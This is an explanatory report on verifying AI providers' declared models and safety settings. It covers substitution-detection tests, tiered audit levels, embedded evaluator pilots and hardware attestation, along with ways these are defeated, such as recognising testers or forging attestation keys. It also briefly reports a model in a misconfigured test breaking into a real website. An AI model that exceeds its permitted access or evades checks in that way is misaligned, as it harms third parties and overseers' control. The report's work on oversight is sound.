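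*z* = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation.

For example, an answer with a total surprisal of 52, an expected surprisal of 40 and a standard deviation of 3 scores (52 − 40)/3 = 4.

The tester doesn't know the service's real temperature, and a wrong guess would make the scores of the whole batch too high or too low. The method therefore tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. This step, called temperature alignment, removes much of the shift that all the answers share, but an answer from another model tends to remain unusual at any temperature.

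The test then counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, fewer than one in 200 answers from an honest provider would score that high. But temperature alignment cannot fully correct for other choices an honest provider might make, such as penalties and system prompts. Mei and colleagues therefore generated answers from the claimed model under 16 to 19 acceptable configurations and simulated 2,000 audits of each. For each configuration, they found the count that only 5% of the audits exceeded, and they used the largest of these counts as the cut-off. The cut-off is five to eight of 200 answers, depending on the model and the length of the answers, and the test flags any service that exceeds it.

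The test's false alarm rate depends heavily on which configurations count as acceptable. When Mei and colleagues left out the repetition penalties, the test wrongly flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits with short answers. Including the penalties lowered the rate to 3.5%.

Mei and colleagues tried the complete method on 26 endpoints that they judged honest from documentation and a brief check that the endpoints obeyed the temperature setting. Seventeen served the model Qwen3.8-27B and nine served Gemma-4-31B. With 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 0.069, whether answers were limited to 30 tokens or 400. A dishonest endpoint could still have been among the 26. If so, some of the alarms counted as false were correct, and the true rate is lower.

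To measure power, Mei and colleagues replaced about 10% of the claimed model's answers with recorded answers from other models. The test had a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 cases, and the median was 0.99. They also adapted two earlier tests, one from Gao and colleagues and one from Zhu and colleagues, to allow for the same range of honest configurations. On short answers, neither adapted test detected the main substitute at all.

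The three weaker results all involve the same substitute, Qwen3.6-27B, which is the previous release of one of the claimed models.

| Where the answers from Qwen3.6-27B came from | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's service | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| The developer's own platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |

The table gives the power at 10% substitution with 200 requests. In the last case the test never caught the substitute, and doubling the requests made no difference. Even when a quarter of the answers came from the older model, the power was only 0.07. So a developer that quietly sends some traffic to its own previous model might escape a test that catches almost every other substitution.

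An audit with a power of 0.33 can still be useful. In the earlier illustration, where cheating gained a developer 10 and the penalty was 40, a power of 0.30 was enough to deter cheating. Testers can also repeat a cheap audit, which helps unless its power is zero. Six independent audits with a power of 0.33 would catch a cheat at least once about 91% of the time. But if each had a false-alarm rate of 0.035, they would also flag an honest service at least once about 19% of the time.

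Mei and colleagues also tested a Qwen endpoint whose host openly adds its own system prompt. The test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones. Mei and colleagues left this endpoint out of the 26 because its prompt made it a special case, but someone inspecting settings might well want to detect it.

Publication helps most here. If a company declares its temperature, penalties and full system prompt, the tester can calibrate the test against that one configuration instead of allowing for 16 or more. Fewer unusual answers may then be enough to raise an alarm. The company also can no longer explain a difference by saying that it runs the right model with different but legitimate settings.

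### Models with secret weights

API-TAIL and the rank-based test need the claimed model's weights, because the tester has to calculate how likely the model was to produce each token. Outsiders therefore cannot use these tests on closed models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and need another reference for comparison.

A reseller's customer can compare the reseller's service with the developer's official one. Miao and colleagues tested 16 models this way, some of them closed, and tried each as a secret substitute for every other. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests, which cost less than five cents. This comparison doesn't help someone who doubts the developer's own settings, because the official service is then the one being tested, and the tester can only compare it with its own earlier behavior.

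| Test | Reference | Requests per audit | Can it check a developer's own closed service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Model weights, or the service's past | About 250 | Only for changes over time |
| Zhu and colleagues | Model weights | 100 | No |
| Mei and colleagues | Model weights | 200 | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Model weights or official service | 1,000 | No |
| Miao and colleagues | Official service | 250 | No |
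| Chauvin and colleagues | The service's past | 15 | Only for changes over time |

Chauvin and colleagues found a very cheap way to compare a model with its past behavior. At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick the likeliest next token, but for some inputs two tokens are so nearly tied that the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the two answers stops appearing. The tester finds a few such inputs, records the answers and keeps sending the same inputs. In their study, hourly checks would cost about 52 cents a year for an average endpoint.

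Over 23 days, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. The public change log of one host, Together AI, confirms one of them. On January 29, the company began redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. With such a log, outsiders can ask a company to explain any lasting change it has not announced. But monitoring for changes cannot show whether a change made the system safer or less safe, and it misses a setting that was already too loose when monitoring began.

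Neither these near-ties nor the choice of a random letter is likely to trigger a safety filter. If a company changed only its biology filter, the answers to such harmless questions could stay the same. To check the filter, a tester has to send requests that it might block.

The same problem affects tests of routing. Miao and colleagues have a method for estimating what share of answers comes from a declared fallback model. In simulations, its typical error was at most about six percentage points with 250 requests and less than two with 2,500. The method is poorly suited to checking how often Fable sends requests to a weaker model, because it assumes that every request has the same chance of going to the fallback. Fable's classifiers route requests by their content, so a question about colours would probably never reach the weaker model.

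Testers can do more when a service also returns the probabilities of its tokens. Cai and colleagues found these more informative than text alone, although tests that use them still need the model's weights for comparison. Outsiders can start testing without permission, but the developer decides how much they can see and can later restrict it. In March 2025, OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic's returned none. Several major providers removed or restricted one feature of their interfaces after researchers showed that they could use it to reconstruct a model's full token probabilities.

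### When only some users get the looser filter

The example with 150 probes assumed that every request went through the same filter. Suppose instead that the company gives the looser filter to a tenth of its users, and that each probe comes from a randomly chosen account. The overall block rate is then 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 90% = 94.5%, only half a percentage point below the declared rate. To keep the same false-alarm rate and power, the tester needs about 12,000 probes instead of 150.

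Text comparisons can also miss a provider that substitutes another model for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a model's answers with answers from a quantized version, the test from Gao and colleagues flagged the mixture no more often than it would flag an honest service. Wang and colleagues' test of tool choice caught a provider that served the genuine model for 30% of requests, but missed one that served it for half.

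If the company can recognise testers and always gives them the strict filter, no number of probes will reveal the looser one, because every answer the testers receive comes from the declared filter. Testers are harder to recognise if they use ordinary accounts and new questions. Wang and colleagues trained a cheaper model to imitate another model's choices on 48 sets of tools. It passed the test on those sets but failed on 12 new ones, which suggests that testers should keep some questions secret and replace them often.

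A filter test is harder to disguise because its probes have to look dangerous enough to trigger the filter, and the company's software gives each one a risk score. A few accounts sending thousands of these requests would stand out from ordinary customers, and the company might reasonably limit or close them. A test with 12,000 probes may therefore need the company's permission.

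## The case for auditors with inside access

Instead of having a tester send 12,000 alarming requests, a company could let the tester read the filter's configuration file, which would take a minute. Brundage and colleagues make a detailed case for this kind of inside access. They think companies should publish more, but they don't think outsiders can decide whether to trust a company from what it publishes.

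Companies have good reason to keep some details confidential, since attackers could use information about safeguards and competitors could use information about training. What companies do publish often takes expertise to interpret. They rarely give the exact conditions of a test, and outsiders cannot tell whether they softened or withheld a bad result. Testing the public product doesn't fill these gaps, because a company may use its most dangerous systems only internally or give some customers a version with fewer guardrails, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose something like financial auditing, in which independent experts examine confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on.

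Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly resist their developers' control, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), as others had earlier, that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, a company's monitoring software may cover only some of the places where it uses the model, and someone who tests only the finished model would never find out.

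### Four levels of assurance

An auditor can spend three weeks or three years on a company, and readers of the audit need to know how long it took. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit gives. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Main access | Duration | Rough cost | What it can miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
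|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test interface with safety classifiers on or off; the company's written statements | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Possible already |
| AAL-2 | Part of the model's internal workings; removal of any safeguard; decision records; staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
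| AAL-3 | Weights, detailed logs and continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion; compromised chips | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

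Brundage and colleagues say the costs are very uncertain, and their dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that serious investment starts soon. Even the cheapest audit costs far more than an outside test, which may cost less than a dollar. If only careful companies pay for audits, the expense adds to their alignment tax and helps their less careful rivals, so Brundage and colleagues want as many companies as possible to take part.

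At AAL-1, auditors can switch the safety classifiers on and off to see how the model behaves without them and how much protection they add. They can also read the model's written reasoning. But they accept most of the company's statements without verifying them, including any claim that customers get the same settings as the auditors.

At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, and they check that the system they examined is the one the company has deployed. They can do this by comparing statistical signatures of the two systems' answers, much as outside testers do. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there had been little research on whether such methods could reliably detect a new system prompt or filter. Later tests detect many prompt changes but reveal little about filters, so an auditor at this level would do better to check filters in the company's records.

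At AAL-3, monitoring continues after the first examination, and a certificate is valid only while its conditions hold. The certificate might specify the model version, the safety configuration and how customers access the system. Auditors would review matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use automatic monitoring for settings that can change at any time. A material change would downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change.

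Nobody has yet agreed on which changes count as material. If every edit to a system prompt suspended the certificate, a company that edits its prompt weekly would rarely hold a valid one. If only a new model suspended it, the company could delete a safety rule from the prompt and keep its certificate. Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers in July and August without replacing the model, so the definition would have determined whether a certificate stayed valid.

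AAL-4 is for cases where the company may be trying hard to deceive its auditors. Chips would sign statements about the software they run, and inspectors would take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Employees who exposed hidden computing power could collect a reward. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses as demanding as an agreement between the United States and China, but they considered it infeasible in January 2026.

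The assurance level that rivals need depends on why they might loosen their settings. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 mostly catch mistakes and negligence. That may be enough in a stag hunt, where companies mainly need confidence in one another. In a prisoner's dilemma, audits have to catch deliberate cheating. Neither level would reliably stop a company determined to cheat, and an AAL-1 audit has almost no chance of catching anything the company can conceal. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers, meaning those within about a year of the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders.

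### Auditing the bill-paying assistant

For the invented assistant that pays a firm's bills, the declared settings include a filter threshold of 0.30 and human approval for payments. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditors would ask for a test account that lets them turn the filter on and off, an overview of the other safeguards, a list of the staff responsible for them, and a signed statement that customers get the declared settings.

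The auditors might then send the same 200 dangerous requests twice. Suppose that with the filter off, the model refuses 120 and answers 80. With the filter on, only 4 get an answer, so the filter has stopped 76 of the 80, or 95%. A customer who ran the test with the filter on would see 4 failures in 200 and might not know whether the filter or the model had stopped the other 196. The difference matters when the company updates the model. If a new version refused only 40 of the requests and the unchanged filter still stopped 95% of the rest, 8 would get through instead of 4.

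The auditors could sign a statement that the filter stopped 95% of such requests on the test account during three weeks of testing. They could report the company's assurance that customers have the same filter, but not confirm it. They would probably miss a script that approves every payment and a second file that raises the threshold to 0.60 for large customers.

For an AAL-2 audit, the auditors would ask for the configuration files, the history of changes and the records of past incidents. They would interview the engineers and the employee who approves payments. They would also need records from the live service to confirm that customers get the declared settings.

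Checking such records can be much more efficient than outside testing. In the earlier example, an outside tester needed about 12,000 probes to detect a filter that was slightly looser for a tenth of users. If the software logs the threshold it applies to each request, and a tenth of requests go through the looser filter, an auditor who picks 30 log entries at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one with the wrong threshold (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). Similarly, if a log of payment approvals showed one employee approving 400 invoices in the same second, the auditors would have good reason to ask whether a script was responsible.

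Rare exceptions are harder to find. If only one request in 1,000 went through the looser filter, the auditors would need about 3,000 entries for a 95% chance of seeing one. They would also need to choose the entries themselves from an unaltered log. Auditors at AAL-2 still assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

The AAL-2 auditors could sign a stronger statement, saying that they had repeated the company's filter tests and compared the declared settings with a sample of live records from, say, four months. In this case they would report that the company used a looser filter for large customers and a script in place of human approval. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct problems before the auditors publish. That is good for safety, but unless the report lists the corrections, a rival might never learn that the company had been running looser settings than it declared.

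### Keeping secrets during an audit

An auditor who can read a system prompt can also leak it, and one who works for several companies might carry ideas from one to another. Brundage and colleagues borrow several precautions from other industries. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on devices the company monitors. Different auditors can examine different parts of the business, so that none of them sees everything. Companies negotiating a merger use *clean teams*, whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. Similarly, someone who had studied one developer's filters would not advise another developer on building its own. Contracts can make auditors liable for leaks.

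Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees the questions in advance can prepare its system for them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the company cannot observe or influence.

A *secure enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a chip that runs code in isolation from the machine's owner. It could protect both the company and the auditor. The company supplies the model, the auditor supplies the questions, and only the results they have agreed to share come out. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, using enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips. The pilot covered only small systems that no customer was using. According to Brundage and colleagues, the method needs to become much more efficient before auditors can use it on frontier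 models.

Attackers can also target auditors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers did not reach any sensitive information.

Outside testing can itself go wrong, as OpenAI reports from a cybersecurity test involving the outside firm Irregular. The models' instructions declared that they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment, so the effective setting let them reach the public internet. A model then broke into a real website that happened to share its name with the test's fictional target.

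### The developers' position

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, supports outside assessment as a complement to a company's internal safety work but not as a replacement for it. Internal teams know their own systems best, and few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. These organisations use different methods, so their results are hard to compare.

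According to the Forum, outsiders can confirm the company's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. They can also apply their own methods, such as trying to break the safeguards, and supply expertise that the company lacks. Repeating a test sometimes shows that the result depended on a small change in the prompt or on the temperature setting. But exact repetition is expensive and may require technology that the company cannot safely share. OpenAI says testers should describe the model's tools and the software around it along with their results, because both affect the model's performance.

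In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI gives an example that supports the Forum. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it tested whether a malicious user could retrain them to be highly capable in areas such as biology or hacking. Few organisations outside the large AI companies could have run that experiment, so outside experts spent several weeks reviewing OpenAI's methods and results instead. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to their advice, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others.

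The main disagreement is about who decides what outsiders examine. The Forum describes developers choosing when to bring in assessors and how thoroughly they should investigate. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen an inquiry when they find something worrying. They also think auditors should count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason. Their position is stronger for checking settings, because a company that controls the scope can keep auditors away from the customers who have the loose filter. The Forum's objection about expertise still matters, since access is little use to an auditor who cannot interpret what the company provides.

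A narrower kind of audit might be easier for companies to accept. Many AI companies have a *safety framework*, a document that describes how they will manage serious risks. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a paper from the research centre GovAI, examines having an outsider check whether a company follows its own framework. Such reviews could improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but they also cost money and create security risks, and they could damage the company's reputation. The paper describes "minimalist", "more ambitious" and "comprehensive" versions, which differ in things like who does the review, what the reviewer sees and how much becomes public.

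A framework gives the reviewer a fixed standard. If the bill-paying company had promised to keep its threshold at or below 0.30, the second file would clearly breach that promise, but a reviewer could hardly find a breach if the company had promised only "appropriate filtering". Rivals would learn much more from these reviews if companies wrote specific settings into their frameworks.

### What auditors had done by December 2026

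Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR received unredacted internal material and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. For a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, as well as a draft of the company's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

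OpenAI has let outsiders examine safeguards more directly. For GPT-5, released in 2025, it commissioned outside tests in several risk areas, and organisations working on cybersecurity and biology tested models both with and without safeguards. AAL-1 calls for this kind of switch. The testers signed confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits the US and British government institutes with improvements to its systems after they assessed its models' capabilities and its safeguards against biological misuse. This is OpenAI's own account, but it suggests that outside examination can lead developers to change their safeguards.

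Anthropic went further in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Three weeks after the announcement, METR published two reports.

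METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gave readers an outsider's assessment based on a private version of the risk report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

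The other report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how confidentiality can limit the evidence an auditor publishes. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Rivals still get a conclusion without most of the evidence behind it, much as they would from a private inspector of settings, so they have to decide how far to trust METR.

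OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but also concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's commitment.

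*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, spend six weeks on site at OpenAI, starting in early December. They can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read the models' unedited reasoning, along with selected internal evaluations and safety documents. OpenAI approves the staff, may request redactions and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, but it can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

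Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement. One of those limits affects any safety setting that depends on what people do. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee said that people approve actions without reading them, Apollo would need OpenAI's formal attestation or independent evidence to publish that.

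On December 5, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

These projects have some features of AAL-2, including staff interviews, internal documents and, in Apollo's case, several months on site. But METR's October work examined Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. None of the projects set out to check whether customers get the settings a company has declared, which is the AAL-2 check that matters most here. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 audits to be feasible by mid-2026. Such audits may be feasible, but these assessments don't yet show that. AAL-3 is further off because it would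 let auditors examine anything they wished, while Transluce has to ask OpenAI for more access.

More audits should follow, because six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

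## The case for proof by hardware and cryptography

An audit lets rivals trust an auditor instead of a company, which helps only if they trust the auditor. Some computer scientists would rather have an AI system produce evidence about its own settings that anyone can check without learning any secrets. In principle, this would remove the need to trust either the company or an auditor.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, argue that this kind of proof would suit the many small developers who run AI agents on messaging platforms. These developers want to keep their system prompts private, and no single auditor has the trust of all their users.

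Incidents in November 2026 strengthened the case for such proof. Many AI services offer "zero data retention", a promise not to keep customers' requests. The security company Dragos reported evidence that several services had mishandled data, including requests covered by that promise. The marketplace OpenRouter then removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list. One developer, MiniMax, acknowledged that its security system had saved links from customers' prompts and later opened them. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) points out that customers had a written policy but no evidence that the software enforced it. Data retention is a privacy setting, but a safety filter's declared threshold can also differ from the one the service actually uses.

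### Remote attestation on the invented assistant

Remote attestation, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) and Jin and colleagues describe it, would work roughly as follows on the assistant that pays a firm's bills, whose configuration record gives a filter threshold of 0.30:

1. The company publishes the program that runs the filter and controls the tools, along with the configuration record. Anyone can build the same software image from them and compute its hash.
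2. The server loads the image into an enclave, the isolated part of the chip. The chip computes the hash of what it has loaded, which engineers call a *measurement*.
3. The user's software sends a request together with a *nonce*, a random number that it uses only once.
4. The assistant answers. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce, and a hash of the request and the answer. It signs with a key that should never leave the chip.
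5. The user's software checks the signature with a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. It then confirms that the nonce and the answer are the right ones, and compares the measurement with the public hash.

Suppose the public hash begins with 7f3a. If someone changes the threshold from 0.30 to 0.60, the new hash will be different, perhaps beginning with c19e, and the last comparison will fail. The nonce stops the company from reusing a report it obtained before the change. The hash of the answer stops the company from attaching a genuine report to an answer from another system.

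The company can also keep some settings secret. It could put only the hash of the system prompt in the public record and have the program reject any system prompt whose hash doesn't match. Users would then know that the assistant was running the same prompt as yesterday, or the one an auditor had approved, without being able to read it.

The measurement covers only the code and configuration that the chip loads at startup. If the image contained a second file with a threshold of 0.60 for large customers, anyone who read the published files would find it. But if the program fetched its thresholds from a database after starting, the measurement would stay the same whatever the database contained. Someone therefore has to read the program to check whether anything it loads later could change its safety settings.

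Human approval is harder to attest. A report can show that the program waits for a message from the employee's account before it pays a bill, but not that a person sent the message, since a script on the employee's computer could send the same one.

### Attaching a test result to a model

A matching hash shows which model is running, but not how good the model is. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to attach a test result to the hash. As in OpenMined's pilot with Anthropic, the developer's weights and the auditor's questions go into an enclave that neither party can see inside.

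One of the design's three protocols, *Prepare*, is optional and compresses a model that is too large for the enclave. The enclave then signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed model, so that people can accept the compressed model as a version of the original.

In the *Attestable Audit* protocol, the enclave creates an encryption key and attests that the key comes from the approved software. The developer sends in the weights encrypted with this key, and the auditor sends in the test the same way. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox so that neither side's code can tamper with the rest of the system. It releases one overall score and a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test. The statement goes into a public log.

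The *Inference* protocol covers everyday use (*inference* means running a trained model). An enclave loads the model, compares its hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer then comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit score. For the invented assistant, the test could consist of dangerous requests, and the enclave could run the filter together with the model. A user would then know that an answer came from the same model and filter that received the published score.

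Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic content. The enclaves had no access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models, so the prototype used ordinary processors and a compressed model.

| | Ordinary processor with enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
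|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper's figure of 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. With the enclave, the cost is about 48 times that of GPU inference. A 300-token answer would take nearly three minutes instead of a second and a half.

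Most of this gap comes from the missing GPU. The enclave reduced speed by only about 10%, although it more than doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with built-in enclave support to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. It could also run the uncompressed model. That matters because the compressed model scored about seven points lower than the full one on general knowledge, so its audit results are only a rough guide to the full model's.

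### Proving that a guardrail ran

An attested audit must be repeated whenever the model changes. Jin and colleagues' method proves only that a particular public guardrail handled an answer before the user saw it, but it still works when the model changes. Their enclave contains the guardrail and a program through which every input, output and tool call must pass. The developer loads its private agent afterwards. In their demonstration, the agent is a Telegram bot, and anyone chatting with it can ask for the proof.

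Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code ten times, a byte of the signed report 100 times, and the answer shown to the user 100 times. The user's check caught all 210 changes.

Running inside the enclave made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower. Signing a report added 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 0.005 seconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much to rent as one that could run the agent without an enclave, but the difference was about 18 cents an hour, or roughly $130 a month. That is a negligible expense for a large company, though it might matter to a hobbyist.

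One of the two proven guardrails that Jin and colleagues tried, Llama Guard 3, was not very accurate. This classifier, which looks for unsafe content, caught 54% of the unsafe messages in their test, and 59% of the messages it flagged were unsafe. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety, especially because a dishonest developer can study the public guardrail and find ways around it.

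The agent's model, GPT-5.1, ran on an outside service, not in the enclave, and so did Llama Guard, which the program reached through OpenRouter. The signed report therefore covers the program that sent each message to Llama Guard and acted on the reply, but not the weights of either model. A user has to trust that OpenRouter's host ran Llama Guard, and outside testers have found signs of undisclosed changes at many OpenRouter endpoints. A developer that runs its own models could put them in the enclave so that the report covers their weights too, but this would cost more.

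### What services attest today

As of September 2026, customers of the best-known AI services could not get such proof. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, studied the documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that none of them supplied zero-knowledge proofs or offered enclave attestation through its programming interface for AI models. Anthropic and Google did sign parts of a model's reasoning, but mainly so that their own servers could recognise the text when a customer sent it back.

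Google, Amazon and Nvidia already sell the components needed for attestation, so Ansari blames its absence on product decisions. Ansari thinks the companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required attested inference.

Some services already attest their software to protect customers' privacy. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the system that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple records the hash of every version of the server software in a public log from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. It also promises to publish the software itself within 90 days. An iPhone will not send a request to a server that cannot attest that it is running software in the log. Users therefore don't have to check the software themselves, and Apple cannot quietly give some of them a different version.

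In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) report in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect that layer too. Google has a similar system, Private AI Compute, in which only attested software runs on the trusted servers. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design and selected components (NCC Group, *Google Private AI Compute Review*, 2025).

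Businesses can buy attested inference from the Canadian developer Cohere. The company told Kerner that every answer comes with a report on the hardware, software and security policies behind it, at no extra charge (*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, 2026). Kerner could not establish whether the system checks its software for each request or only when it starts.

A developer could use the same technology to attest to a filter's threshold. But customers have much less reason to want proof that a filter is strict than proof that nobody is reading their data, so the demand would probably have to come from regulators or rivals.

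In these privacy systems, attestation also leaves a lot of work to the people who read the software. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues examined Apple's system from outside in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026). Apple publishes its server software in compiled form, which is hard to read, and releases only part of the source code. Researchers cannot rebuild the compiled version from the source to confirm that the two match.

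In one attested system, the live service apparently did not match the published source code. The code verifies the signature on a kind of access token, but the service accepted tokens with invalid signatures. Dittmar and colleagues concluded that the check existed but seemed to be switched off. The immediate harm was small because each request also needed another valid token, but someone who relied on the published code would have been wrong about this setting.

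Kang and colleagues audited six enclave-based systems for AI inference and found nine recurring kinds of failure. In some cases, verification could succeed even though the service was running the wrong model or nobody had checked the settings for generating text. In others, there was no evidence that the processor and the GPU had worked on the same request. All of these failures could happen with chips that worked perfectly, because the flaws were in what the surrounding software had the chips attest and what it compared.

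Kang's remedy is *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a program behaves in a specified way on every input. One of the team's two systems, for the very small model Qwen3-0.6B, shows that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and goes only to the customer who asked. The other shows that a simple program for running Llama-2-7B cannot create, change or delete files. These are privacy guarantees for small systems, but a similar proof might show that the invented assistant never passes a request with a risk score above 0.30.

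### When the company can open the machine

The main objection to attestation is that the company being inspected often has physical access to the chip that produces the attestation. In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used such access, and equipment costing less than $1,000, to obtain secret keys that Intel's enclaves rely on for attestation. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The machines they attacked were fully up to date and fully trusted by Intel.

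Anyone with such a key can sign a report about software that isn't running. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how Chuang and colleagues forged a report with nonsensical measurements that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. They also ran GPU work without any enclave protection while passing Nvidia's attestation, and extracted signing keys from software in an AMD enclave.

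The company behind the invented assistant could use such a key to run the filter at 0.60 while sending every user a signed report with the hash for 0.30. Users' software would accept the report because the signature, nonce and hash would all be correct.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to protect against physical attacks (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*). Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change that position. AMD had no plans for a fix, and according to The Hacker News (2025) there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel told them an update cannot fix the underlying weakness in current chips.

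The manufacturers' position makes some sense for ordinary cloud customers, who worry mostly about hackers and trust the cloud company to guard its building. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Schneier (2025) objected that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to counter. His objection is the stronger argument when outsiders are checking safety settings, because the people who can open the server may work for the company whose claims are in doubt.

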